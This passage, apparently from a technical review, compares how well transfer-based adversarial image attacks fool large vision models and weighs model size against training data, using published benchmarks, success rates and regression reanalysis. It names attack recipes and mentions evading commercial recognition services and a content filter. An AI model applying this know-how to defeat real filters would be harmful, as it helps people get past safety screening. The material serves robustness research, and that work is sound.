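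A second experiment varied the surrogate's pretraining and kept its architecture fixed. Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and let it query the target, ViT-L/16, for their labels, so this was not a pure transfer attack. Adversarial images made on a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch on this data caused an error rate of 7.6% on the target. Pretraining the surrogate on ImageNet-21K raised the rate to 47.0%. Since 5,000 images are very few for training a transformer, the pretrained surrogate was probably also a much better classifier. The gain may therefore not come only from features it shared with the target.

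BiT-M-R152x4 looks very robust in some tests and not at all robust in others. Mahmood and colleagues attacked it on ImageNet using its own gradients and a budget of about 16/255. After a single FGSM step, it classified 60.9% of the images correctly, compared with 11.8% for a ResNet-50. After 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM from a random starting point, both models had 0.0% accuracy.

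Mahmood and colleagues also plotted the labels that BiT-M-R152x4 gave to one photograph as they moved it along the gradient and along a random direction. The model's label was correct everywhere on the plot. They link this to the model's size, but the plot covers only two directions around one photograph, and 20 steps of PGD fooled the model on every test image. A large target can therefore seem immune to single steps in a few directions and still have many adversarial images nearby.

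Mahmood and colleagues ran an ensemble attack that added the gradients of ViT-L/16 and BiT-M-R152x4. With equal weights, the attack cut BiT's accuracy to 0.2% but left ViT-L/16 at 56.7%. With 99% of the weight on ViT-L/16, the accuracies were 12.0% and 13.3%. BiT's gradient is probably much larger, so in an equal mix it determines the sign for most pixels. Both attacks used both models' gradients, so neither result is a transfer rate. But the equal-weight result shows that images shaped mostly by BiT, a 940-million-parameter model, can leave a transformer correct more than half the time.

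### Visible patches

Most transfer attacks change every pixel slightly. An adversarial patch instead replaces a small part of the image, with no limit on how much those pixels change. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten such patches and tested them on 127 ImageNet classifiers, grouped by type of training.

Each patch is 50 pixels wide and 50 high, about 5% of a 224-by-224 image, and has one chosen wrong label $t$, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues optimised it against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together:

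$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} L\big(f_m(x_j \oplus A\delta),\, t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $A$ is a random rotation and shift, and $\oplus$ pastes the result onto the image $x_j$. The loss is lowest when all three surrogates return the label $t$ for all 20 training images, whatever the rotation and shift. Each finished patch was then pasted onto 5,000 other images.

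They give exact results for 15 of the classifiers, three in each group. The table shows the group averages. The relative drop is the shortcut described earlier, which tends to slightly underestimate the attack success rate.

| Training type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Relative drop | Patch's chosen label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 61.3% | 16.5% | 73% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 33% | 7.1% |
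| Extra image augmentation | 67.3% | 43.9% | 35% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Much more training data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 16% | 4.7% |

The group trained on more data had the smallest average drop in accuracy, about half that of ordinary ImageNet models, but its three members differ widely. Two of them, from a project on billion-scale semi-supervised learning, lost 8% and 11% of their accuracy. The third, from a project on weakly supervised pretraining, lost 31%, about as much as an ordinary GoogLeNet. It also ranked the patch's target label among its ten most likely labels 49% of the time. Extra data alone evidently doesn't guarantee resistance, and with only three models, the group average depends heavily on which ones Pintor and colleagues chose.

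Some of the drop is not caused by transfer, because a patch also hides part of the object. Pintor and colleagues found that even random patches reduced accuracy. Across all 127 models, accuracy with random patches rose almost linearly with clean accuracy. With the optimised patches, the models trained on more data did only slightly better than a similar trend predicts, and Pintor and colleagues attribute much of these models' advantage to their higher clean accuracy.

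Pintor and colleagues report no parameter counts, so their results can't show how model size affects resistance. Because the patches are visible and have no limit on how much each pixel can change, nobody can convert these drops into success rates at 8/255 or 16/255.

### Commercial image-recognition services

Commercial services are the targets most like the content filter described at the beginning, because the attacker really doesn't know what model is behind them. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. Outsiders don't know these models' size or training data, although Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that it has access to billions of images a day.

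Mao and colleagues trained small surrogates (ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3) on ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images per class. Some of the ResNets started from weights trained on all of ImageNet. They combined the surrogates with different training sets and nine attacks to get 180 settings, and made adversarial versions of 200 photographs in each setting. They did this for both object recognition and guessing a person's gender from a photograph.

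Success is hard to define for an attack on a commercial service. An ImageNet classifier returns one of 1,000 labels, but a commercial service returns several labels from a much longer list, each with its own confidence. For a clean photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but a test based only on the top label would count this as a mistake before any attack. Mao and colleagues therefore extended the usual measures to handle multiple labels, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of ImageNet benchmarks.

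Mao and colleagues found that transfer attacks performed poorly on average, but every kind they tried had a success rate significantly above zero. Single-step attacks did better than iterative ones, as Dong and colleagues also found when they compared FGSM with I-FGSM. Mao and colleagues recommend FGSM for attacks on object recognition. Deeper surrogates weren't consistently better or worse, and no surrogate architecture was best against every service.

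The overall size of the perturbation, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, predicted transfer success much better than the largest change to any single pixel. This supports the earlier suspicion that FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM partly because it changes the image more.

The poor average result is weak evidence of what a stronger attack could do. The nine attacks include FGSM, PGD and several methods that search for the smallest successful perturbation, but none uses momentum, random resizing or averaging over altered images. A surrogate that can distinguish only ten classes is also weaker than publicly available ImageNet classifiers.

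### TA-Bench and the strength of the attack

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a better attack changes the result. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, includes 25 ImageNet classifiers and more than 30 attacks. Each of ten classifiers serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. These ten range from ResNet-50 and VGG-19 to vision transformers such as ViT-B and Swin-B, and none is close to foundation scale.

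Every attack starts from the same 5,000 clean images, all of which the targets classify correctly. The attacker takes 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each target resizes and crops the image in its usual way before classifying it, which weakens the attacks slightly. Li and colleagues report the targets' accuracy under attack. Because the targets classify every clean image correctly, the attack success rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

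Under I-FGSM, the targets' average accuracy was 91.58%, so the attack succeeded on 8.4% of the images. Li and colleagues then searched for the best combination of image alterations and update rules. With the same models, images and budget, the best combination reduced average accuracy to 42.42%, a success rate of 57.6%. Testing only with I-FGSM would have underestimated the targets' vulnerability almost sevenfold.

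The combination is called UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, after its parts. Before computing each gradient, the attacker adds uniform random noise to the image (UN), removes a random half of the perturbation, patch by patch (DP), resizes the image at random (DI²) and shifts it by up to three pixels (TI). PI is a form of momentum from the same paper as EMI-FGSM. The attacker makes only one altered version of the image per step, so the combination needs no more gradient calculations than MI-FGSM.

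Nearly all of the improvement comes from altering the image. Momentum alone (MI-FGSM) raised the success rate from 8.4% to only 12.4%, and replacing PI with ordinary momentum in the full combination changed the result by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding more alterations usually helped, but randomly rescaling the pixel values made the best combination slightly weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that the image then no longer resembles anything the surrogate learned to classify.

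They also checked whether some published attacks, including variance tuning (the method behind VMI-FGSM), work for the reasons their inventors gave. A simple baseline that adds random noise to the image and averages the gradients transferred better than variance tuning with the same number of gradient calculations. This fits the earlier derivation of VMI-FGSM's update.

Adding ILA++, which works on the features in a middle layer of the surrogate, raised the combination's average success rate from 57.6% to 58.5%. Some of the largest gains came from methods that work only with certain surrogates. SE, a method for vision transformers, reached 81.4% with the base-sized transformer DeiT-B as the surrogate. Doubling the budget to 16/255 raised the combination's average from 57.6% to 77.3%, while I-FGSM still reached only 16.3%.

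### The fifteen additional targets

In an appendix, Li and colleagues report attacks on 15 more models, including the targets most relevant to foundation-scale classifiers. Among the 15 are EVA-L, EVA02-L, BEiT-L, ViT-L and EfficientNet-L2. EVA-L and EVA02-L are smaller members of the EVA family, with roughly 300 million parameters each. EfficientNet-L2 is probably the largest of the 15, at about 480 million.

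The table shows the average success rate on both sets of targets. The rates in the first two rows are also averaged over all ten surrogates. The last two attacks add further methods to the combination. MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate into a range of slightly different models and samples one at each step. LinBP calculates the gradient as if part of the surrogate were linear.

| Surrogate and attack | Original targets | Fifteen additional targets |
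|---|---|---|
| All ten, I-FGSM | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| All ten, combination | 57.6% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-50, I-FGSM | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, combination | 64.3% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-50, combination and MoreBayesian | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, combination and LinBP | 81.2% | 69.2% |

The additional targets were harder to fool in every row, but the strength of the attack mattered far more than the set of targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, replacing I-FGSM with the combination raised the success rate on the additional targets from 10.1% to 47.6%. Part of the gap between the columns may arise because Li and colleagues picked the best combination and tuned the other methods on the original ten models. ILA++ helped slightly on the original targets but not on the additional ones.

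Li and colleagues report only averages over the fifteen targets, with no separate result for EVA-L or EVA02-L. Under the best attack, in the bottom row, the targets averaged 30.8% accuracy. Four of them could have classified every image correctly if the other eleven got almost everything wrong, so the average doesn't rule out that EVA-L, EVA02-L and EfficientNet-L2 all resisted completely, although this is unlikely.

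The averages probably overstate the success rate on the modern models in the group, because five of the fifteen are older or simpler convolutional networks (MobileNet V2, DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-101, SENet-154 and RepVGG-B3). Elsewhere in the benchmark, Li and colleagues used the same combination with a ResNet-152 surrogate, and it fooled three networks of this kind (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3) on an average of 93% of images.

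If images made on a ResNet-50 fool the five older networks just as often, the average of 47.6% implies a success rate of only about 25% on the other ten, which include the EVA models. If the rate on the older networks is 80%, the rate on the other ten is 31%. By comparison, images made on a ResNet-152 fooled four base-sized transformers 54% of the time. On this rough estimate, images made on a ResNet fool large modern classifiers about half as often as they fool base-sized ones.

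The ten newer targets also vary in architecture, training data and image resolution, so the difference doesn't show that size alone causes it. If the filter for clean accuracy covered only the original ten models, some errors on the newer targets would be ordinary mistakes.

TA-Bench also assumes that the attacker has a surrogate trained on the same dataset as the target, or can train one. All 25 models assign ImageNet labels directly, without a text encoder. The results therefore apply best to large models trained on ImageNet, and less well to zero-shot classifiers such as CLIP.

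### A claim about CLIP

In an appendix to *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) claim that CLIP, a zero-shot classifier pretrained on web images, strongly resists adversarial images made for other models. However, they didn't measure CLIP's accuracy on such images. They inferred its resistance from another experiment, in which CLIP helped to check the test images.

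In that experiment, an image generator repeatedly changes the style of a photograph to increase the tested model's loss. After each change, CLIP, another image-text model called CoCa, and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt vote on whether the picture still shows its original class. The process stops when the majority rejects an image, and the last accepted version goes into the test set. The score is the tested model's accuracy on these images divided by its clean accuracy, so a low score means the generated images were hard.

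Zhang and colleagues then repeated the process, starting from images they had first attacked with FGSM using the tested model's gradients. They argue that if these images had fooled CLIP, it would have rejected the heavily changed versions, leaving only easy images and producing a high score. Since FGSM "barely affects" the score, they conclude that CLIP was not fooled.

The score rose from 57.80 to 65.79, which by their own reasoning is a sign that CLIP rejected more of the hard images. They also suggest that the later style changes probably erased the FGSM perturbation. If so, few if any of the images were still adversarial when CLIP received them, and the score doesn't measure whether CLIP resists such images.

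The attack was also very weak. It took a single step with a budget of 0.003, or about 0.8/255, which is a tenth of the budget in TA-Bench and less than the difference between two adjacent 8-bit pixel values. The tested model's reported accuracy is 95.38% with ordinary images and 95.30% with the FGSM images. If the second figure is its accuracy on the attacked images, the attack had almost no effect even on the model whose gradients it used.

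Several other details make the result hard to apply to a large ImageNet target. The 95.38% accuracy matches that of the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, so the images were probably tiny. CLIP was only one of three voters, and the other two could have accepted an image that it rejected. The CLIP model was also a small version, ViT-B/32, whose image encoder has fewer than 100 million parameters.

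A separate white-box test in the same appendix shows that this CLIP model is not inherently robust. Zhang and colleagues used the model's own gradients to reduce the probability of the correct label from 67% to 18% in 80 steps and raise that of a chosen wrong label from under 1% to 33%. An adversarially trained transformer did slightly worse in the same test. None of this measures how often an image made on an ImageNet surrogate would fool CLIP.

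### Which targets reach a billion parameters?

The table lists the tests by target. Success rates from different rows aren't directly comparable, because the datasets, budgets and definitions of success differ.

| Study | Surrogate | Target | Image encoder (a billion or more?) | Pretraining data | Attack and budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | ResNet-56 | ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10 | about 300 million (no) | 14 million labelled images | MI-FGSM, 8/255 | 5.2% |
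| Mahmood and colleagues | ResNet-56 | BiT-M-R101x3 on CIFAR-10 | under 400 million (no) | 14 million labelled images | MI-FGSM, 8/255 | 11.8% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | models from other families | BiT-M-R152x4 on ImageNet | about 940 million (almost) | 14 million labelled images | several, 16/255 | described as low |
| Pintor and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together | three models trained on more data | not reported | much larger than ImageNet | visible patch, no pixel budget | 8% to 31% (relative drop) |
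| Mao and colleagues | ResNets, VGG-16, Inception-v3 | four commercial services | unknown | unknown | nine basic attacks | poor on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | probably ResNet-18 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | under 100 million (no) | 400 million captioned images | FGSM, 0.8/255 | not measured |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | fifteen models, including EVA-L and EVA02-L | up to about 480 million (no) | mixed | combination, 8/255 | 47.6% on average |
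| Li and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | the same fifteen models | up to about 480 million (no) | mixed | combination and LinBP, 8/255 | 69.2% on average |

BiT-M-R152x4 has close to a billion parameters but was pretrained on too little data. CLIP ViT-B/32 was pretrained on enough data, but its image encoder is less than a tenth of the required size. The commercial services may meet both the size and data thresholds, but outsiders can't confirm it.

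Basic attacks produce the lowest success rates, and the strongest attack and a more modern surrogate produce the highest. So the low figures for ViT-L/16 and BiT are weak evidence that large pretrained models resist transfer attacks in general. TA-Bench gives better evidence because its attacks are much stronger, but its largest targets have 480 million parameters, and it doesn't test encoders above a billion, such as DINOv2-g and DINOv3. Zimmerli and colleagues tested DINOv2-g, but not with transfer attacks.

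## Does the target's size or the amount of its training data matter more?

In the broadest comparison available, by Zimmerli and colleagues, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 12.5 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training images lowers it by about half a point. However, none of their attacks used a surrogate, and the half-point figure is much less certain than it looks. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues varied size and data separately in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) and found that a larger model gains little unless it also has more data. The few transfer attacks on models of different sizes are inconclusive.

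### The confound

Training a model with a billion parameters is expensive, so few developers would train one on a small dataset. Large models therefore tend to have large training sets. If a large model resists an attack better than a small one, the reason may be its size, its training data, or both.

One way to separate the effects of size and training data is to compare pairs of models that differ in only one respect. For example, all four DINOv2 models learned from the same 142 million images, so their data can't explain the differences between them. But such pairs are scarce, and the candidates often differ in something else too, such as image resolution.

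The alternative is joint regression, which fits one formula to many models, with separate coefficients for size and amount of training data. Each coefficient estimates what happens when one factor changes and the other stays fixed. This method uses every model, but it can separate the two effects only if there are enough small models trained on a lot of data and large models trained on little.

Mao and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of the attacker's choices, such as whether to pretrain the surrogate. They couldn't do the same for the targets, whose size and training data are unknown. They found that a more accurate service could be easier to fool, so a large model's lower error rate on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that it resists transfer attacks.

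### Thirty-six models, but no surrogates

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered the test images in six ways:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a pattern of semi-transparent circles over the image, at four opacities
- seven denser masks made of nested polygons
- objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds
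- ImageNet-C, which adds 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes

None of these tests is a transfer attack, and the changes have no pixel budget. Zimmerli and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks. In the earlier toy model, a transfer attack also depends on $p$, the agreement between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, which these tests don't involve.

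The altered images remain recognisable to people. Six participants sorted images from ten ImageNet classes under one of the densest masks, at about half opacity, and got 93.3% right. DINOv2-B got 86.5% right and an ordinary ResNet-50 only 26.2%. But a ResNet-50 trained on similar masks for three epochs reached 87.2%. A little training on a known type of attack can therefore make up for a much smaller model and dataset. The gain mostly disappeared when the masks had unfamiliar colours.

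The overall score for each model is the average of its success rates in the six categories. Taken one at a time, a tenfold increase in training images lowers this score by 3.16 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 13.39. Because dataset size and model size have a correlation of 0.59, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

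The size coefficient barely changes, but the data coefficient falls by 85%. In their tables, a model with ten times as many training images has on average about 1.6 times as many parameters, an increase of 0.216 on the logarithmic scale. The data-only figure therefore includes part of the effect of size:

$$0.46 + 12.53 \times 0.216 \approx 3.2$$

Only about half a point of the apparent effect of data remains once size has its own coefficient.

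Zimmerli and colleagues give no margins of error, but 95% intervals can be calculated from their tables. For a tenfold increase in parameters, the interval runs from a drop of about 3 points to a drop of 22. For a tenfold increase in data, it runs from a drop of 3.7 points to a rise of 2.8. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 36 models as independent, when many belong to the same few families. Removing one model, a masked autoencoder that classified only 52.3% of clean images correctly, changes the data coefficient from a drop of 0.5 points to a rise of 0.9. The fit is therefore good evidence that size matters in these tests, but it doesn't rule out an effect of training data.

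The effects also differ greatly between categories, which the average doesn't show. For ImageNet-R alone, the same formula gives a drop in success rate of about 9 points for a tenfold increase in either model size or training data. In the other five categories together, more data is associated with slightly higher success rates. SigLIP B/16, which has a 93-million-parameter image encoder and was trained on billions of web images, lost only 8.0% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 17.9% for the much larger DINOv2-g, probably because web images include many drawings and paintings. The order reversed under the polygon masks, which had success rates of 55.5% against SigLIP and 8.1% against DINOv2-g. It's unclear which of these categories, if any, behaves most like a transfer attack.

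### DINOv2-g does better than the formula predicts

DINOv2-g, the only foundation-scale encoder among the 36, has 1.14 billion parameters and learned from 142 million images. The logarithms are 9.06 and 8.15, so the formula predicts

$$137.67 - 0.46 \times 8.15 - 12.53 \times 9.06 \approx 20.4\%$$

The measured rate is 10.3%, the lowest of all 36 models and about half the prediction.

A gap of 10 points is about the formula's typical error across the 36 models, and the formula explains only 29% of the variation between them. But the other three DINOv2 models also did better than predicted, by 9 to 15 points, so the family probably has some advantage that the formula leaves out.

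Zimmerli and colleagues favour data curation as the explanation. Meta selected DINOv2's training images partly by searching for ones similar to those in existing benchmarks, while most CLIP datasets are less selective. If curation is the reason, the benefit may come more from the training images' similarity to the test images than from their general quality. The classification layer on top of DINOv2 also learned from ImageNet labels, which the zero-shot CLIP models did not use.

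Several results make curation look less decisive. SwinV2-L, a supervised transformer trained on 14 million ImageNet images, beat its prediction by even more, with 16.8% against a predicted 30.4%. ImageNet is also curated, but an ordinary ViT-L/32 trained on the same number of ImageNet images did almost 12 points worse than predicted, despite having more parameters than SwinV2-L. Architecture and training method can evidently shift the result as much as whatever helps DINOv2.

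DINOv2-g's lead also depends heavily on the masks, which make up two of the six categories. SigLIP 2 So400m, trained on far more web images, has an overall rate of 15.6%. Without the two mask categories, SigLIP 2 So400m averages 9.2% and DINOv2-g averages 10.0%.

Self-supervised training alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage. The original DINO model, trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, has an overall rate of 45.6%, while DINOv2-B, with nearly the same number of parameters, has 22.1%. Meta changed both the data and the training method between the two models, so we can't tell from this pair which change helped. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) compared the original DINO transformers with supervised ones under transfer attacks and found them equally vulnerable.

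### Counting text models as parameters

Seventeen of the 36 models come with a text model, whose parameters count towards the published size but probably add little resistance to attack. These 17 models also have the most training data, which makes the effects of size and data harder to separate.

PaliGemma is the extreme case. Given its 2.9 billion parameters, the formula predicts a success rate of 14.3%, but the measured rate is 32.0%. Only about 400 million of those parameters are in its image encoder, a SigLIP So400m. Removing PaliGemma from the fit raises the size coefficient from 12.5 to 15.7.

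A more thorough correction keeps all 36 models and counts only the image encoder of each CLIP, SigLIP and PaliGemma model. The table compares the results.

| | Published parameter counts | Image encoders only |
|---|---|---|
| Drop per tenfold increase in parameters | 12.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Drop per tenfold increase in images | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Variation explained | 29% | 40% |
| Prediction for DINOv2-g | 20.4% | 15.5% |

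Counting text models therefore made size look less important than it is in these tests. The correction also removes about half of the gap between DINOv2-g's predicted and measured rates, which leaves less for curation to explain. The data coefficient is larger than before, but it could still be zero.

### Matched pairs

The same tables contain several matched pairs. The drops in the last column use image-encoder sizes.

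| Model | What increases | Attack success rate | Drop per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 S to B | parameters, 23 to 87 million | 32.6% to 22.1% | 18 points |
| DINOv2 B to L | parameters, 87 to 306 million | 22.1% to 12.6% | 17 points |
| DINOv2 L to g | parameters, 306 million to 1.14 billion | 12.6% to 10.3% | 4 points |
| BEiT B to L | parameters, 86 to 307 million | 28.6% to 21.0% | 14 points |
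| ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/32 | parameters, 88 to 307 million | 40.8% to 39.7% | 2 points |
| EVA-02 CLIP B/16 to L/14 | parameters, about 86 to 300 million | 29.7% to 18.5% | 20 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION images, 413 million to 2 billion | 41.9% to 40.2% | 2.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP images, 400 million to 2.5 billion | 27.1% to 24.3% | 3.5 points |
| BEiTv2-B | labelled images, 1.2 to 14 million | 25.4% to 20.1% | 5 points |

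In both the paired comparisons and the regression, a tenfold increase in parameters usually helps more than a tenfold increase in data. But all three data pairs show a larger effect of data than the regression does, probably because the regression compares datasets of very different kinds. DINOv2 does better with 142 million images than CLIP does with two billion, which makes extra data look useless, although more data from the same source does help.

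The effect of the target's size varies widely and almost vanishes between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32, which both use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Attacks succeed about 32% of the time against ViT-L/16, compared with 39.7% against ViT-L/32, although the two models have the same number of parameters and pretraining images. ViT-L/16 uses smaller patches and therefore does more computation per image, so part of the apparent effect of size in other comparisons may come from patch size.

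The most relevant row for foundation-scale targets compares DINOv2-L with DINOv2-g. Increasing the parameter count almost fourfold removed only 2.3 points, while similar increases between smaller models removed about 10 each. This is a single pair, and there was less left to remove, but it's a reason not to extend the straight-line formula to encoders with several billion parameters.

### One size of CLIP, four datasets

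Zimmerli and colleagues also compare four versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 in detail. The table gives the success rate in each category.

| | MetaCLIP 400M | MetaCLIP full | DFN-2B | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 400 million | 2.5 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Colour changes | 10.3% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Circles | 53.3% | 46.7% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Polygon masks | 37.2% | 35.3% | 37.9% | 29.7% |
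| Pasted objects | 23.4% | 21.3% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 28.9% | 24.9% | 22.0% | 15.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| Overall | 27.1% | 24.3% | 24.0% | 18.5% |

The two models trained on two billion images differ by 5.5 points, about twice the gain from training MetaCLIP on six times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute EVA-02's lead to training on a mix of LAION-2B and COYO-700M. They describe the four architectures as identical, but EVA-02 is a modified transformer with its own earlier pretraining stage, so its lead can't be attributed to data alone.

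DFN-2B, which Apple built by filtering web images for quality, is a better test of curation. The model trained on it resists colour changes and mild damage better than either MetaCLIP model, but it does worse under heavy masks. With the most opaque circles, attacks succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for MetaCLIP 400M, which was trained on a fifth as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that this is because the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

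They also compare web-crawled datasets with all others. At the same number of training images, attack success rates are about 6.6 points higher against models trained on web-crawled data. But their tables reproduce the published lines only if the web-crawled group consists of the CLIP models and PaliGemma. That grouping leaves out SigLIP, which was also trained on web images collected by Google. The comparison mostly separates CLIP from other models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of curation.

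### When size and data vary separately

Bhojanapalli and colleagues at Google had a better design for separating the two factors. They used vision transformers and wide ResNets of several sizes, each pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million labelled images (the largest set was JFT) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most sizes appear with every dataset, so one factor can be varied while the other is held fixed.

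The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each model lost on ImageNet-C, calculated from their results. This shortcut slightly underestimates the attack success rate.

| Model | Parameters | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 33.0% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 35.5% | 17.7% | 12.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | not tested | 16.4% | 10.9% |
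| ResNet-50x1 | 23 million | 39.9% | 33.9% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 32.3% | 23.0% | 15.9% |

The larger transformer does worse than the smaller one when both are trained on 1.3 million images, but 6.8 points better when both are trained on 300 million. The benefit of more data also depends on the model's size. Going from 1.3 million to 300 million images improves ViT-L/16 by almost 23 points but ResNet-50x1 by only 5, and the small ResNet gains nothing from the last increase in data.

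This is an interaction, and the formula by Zimmerli and colleagues has no place for one. A formula that allows it needs an extra term, where $D$ is the number of images and $P$ the number of parameters:

$$\text{ASR} = c - a\log_{10} D - b\log_{10} P - d\,(\log_{10} D)(\log_{10} P)$$

A tenfold increase in parameters now lowers the success rate by $b + d\log_{10} D$. If $d$ is positive, extra parameters lower the success rate more when there are more images, and extra images lower it more when there are more parameters. Whether size or data matters more then depends on the target. A large model trained on little data would benefit most from more data, while a small model trained on plenty of data would benefit most from more parameters.

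The same pattern appears on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Testing other models on these photographs resembles a transfer attack, since the images were selected using one small model. ViT-L/16 classified 6.7% of them correctly with 1.3 million pretraining images and 44.0% with 300 million. With the same increase in data, the smaller ViT-B/16 improved only from 7.0% to 25.5%. Even the best model in the study, ViT-H/14 with 300 million images, misclassified 44% of the photographs, compared with 12% of ordinary ImageNet images.

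Gradient-based attacks follow this pattern less closely. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also ran white-box PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255. They conclude that larger models and larger datasets generally improve robustness, though with diminishing returns above 300 million parameters in the models pretrained on JFT. But ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack fell from 14.3% to 10.3% to 5.4% as its pretraining data grew, even though the extra data made it considerably more robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Robustness to corruptions therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness to gradient-based attacks, which is the main reason not to apply the coefficients from Zimmerli and colleagues to transfer attacks.

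### Transfer attacks on models of different sizes

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested each transformer's adversarial images on a ResNet, and vice versa. One target, ResNet-152x4, has 965 million parameters and was pretrained on 300 million images, which brings it closer to foundation scale than any target with a published success rate in the previous section. Adversarial images made with its own gradients reduced its accuracy from 86.1% to 17.9%, but those made on ViT-L/32 reduced it only to 85.4%, a success rate of roughly 1%.

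This can't be taken as the success rate of a realistic attack. The budget was an eighth of the one in TA-Bench, and the attack was PGD without any of the methods that improve transfer. The surrogate also had 307 million parameters and the same pretraining data as the target, unlike an ImageNet-sized model.

The results also show no trend. Across all 24 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, the transferred images reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, or 25 images out of 1,000. Images made with ResNets reduced transformers' accuracy by an average of 0.8 points with 1.3 million pretraining images and 0.4 points with 300 million. Images made with transformers reduced ResNets' accuracy by an average of 1.5 and 1.7 points, respectively. Every pair also combined two different architectures, and the surrogate's size and training data changed along with the target's.

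Comparing models within one family avoids the difference in architecture. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that transfer within a family weakens as the models get larger, and links this to the number of attention blocks, the repeated units that make up a transformer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) also reports less transfer among larger transformers. These findings could mean that large targets are harder to fool or that large surrogates produce images that transfer badly. Patch size also matters, as it did for the masks and corruptions. The 2023 paper found extremely high transfer between transformers with the same patch size.

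Transfer between two Big Transfer models helps separate the effect of the target's size from that of its training data. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood et al., 2021) reports rates of 28% and 24.9% on ImageNet between BiT-M-R50x1 and BiT-M-R152x4, presumably one for each direction. These models share an architecture family and pretraining data, but the larger one has about 40 times as many parameters. If the larger model were much harder to fool, the two rates should differ by far more than 3 points. Both rates are low for such closely related models, so a large gap in size may weaken transfer whichever model is the target.

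*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested attacks on pretrained encoders that were not designed around a particular task, such as classification. With white-box access to the encoder, these attacks succeeded more often on smaller models, which the paper attributes to their smaller feature spaces. Attacks transferred more often between models of different sizes with the same type of pretraining than between unrelated models, but still inconsistently. The results therefore show no clear relationship between size and transfer, despite larger models' advantage in the white-box test.

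There is also one transfer result for DINOv2, from a different task. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors that use a pretrained encoder to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Perturbations made on other encoders fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. Those made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%. The paper credits DINOv2's architecture rather than its size or training data. The parts it credits include register tokens, which are extra inputs that keep a few image patches from producing abnormally large features.

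Even this result may overstate DINOv2's resistance. After the attack, the detector's AUC was only about 0.60 to 0.65. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake image above a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The success rate of 8% to 10% therefore greatly understates how much the attack disturbed the detector's scores, unless the detector was already poor on clean images.

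## Does training on ImageNet labels make a large model easier to fool?

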